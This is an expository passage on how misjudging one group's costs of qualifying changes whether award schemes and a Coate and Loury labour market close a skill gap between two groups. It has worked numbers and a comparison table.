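Whether a rule closes a gap depends on the size of its effect as well as the direction. In the earlier example of awards for contributions, the company expects to raise group A's base rate from 60% to 70% and group D's from 40% to 70%. Group D makes θ/c extra contributions, so if its costs are 20% higher than the company thinks, its base rate rises by 30/1.2 = 25 percentage points instead of 30.

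In Coate and Loury's labour market, the same mistake does more damage. Suppose the costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in group A, and the company thinks they are spread evenly between 0 and 15 in group D. It makes qualifying worth 6 to group A and 9 to group D, expecting 60% of each to qualify. If group D's costs actually run from 0 to 18, only 9/18 = 50% of the group qualifies.

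| Group D's true costs | Base rates with awards (A, D) | Gap | Base rates in the labour market (A, D) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the company thinks | 70%, 70% | 0 | 60%, 60% | 0 |
| 20% higher | 70%, 65% | 5 | 60%, 50% | 10 |
| 20% lower | 70%, 77.5% | −7.5 | 60%, 75% | −15 |

In every row, both groups are more skilled than they would be without the incentive. But when group D's costs are 20% higher, a quarter of the original 20-point gap remains with awards. In the labour market, where equal error rates would also have left a 20-point gap, half remains. If both groups' costs were 20% higher, the gap would be only 3.3 points with awards and zero in the labour market, so the company mainly has to get the difference between the groups' costs right.

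Misjudging what people know about the rule can have a similar effect. If uncertainty led group D to improve by a fifth less than expected, as with the applicant who memorised more and practised less, the awards would leave a gap of six points.

The company's award scheme keeps the gap within two percentage points as long as group D's actual costs are no more than about 7% higher or 6% lower than the company assumes. In the labour market, the margin is about 3% either way.
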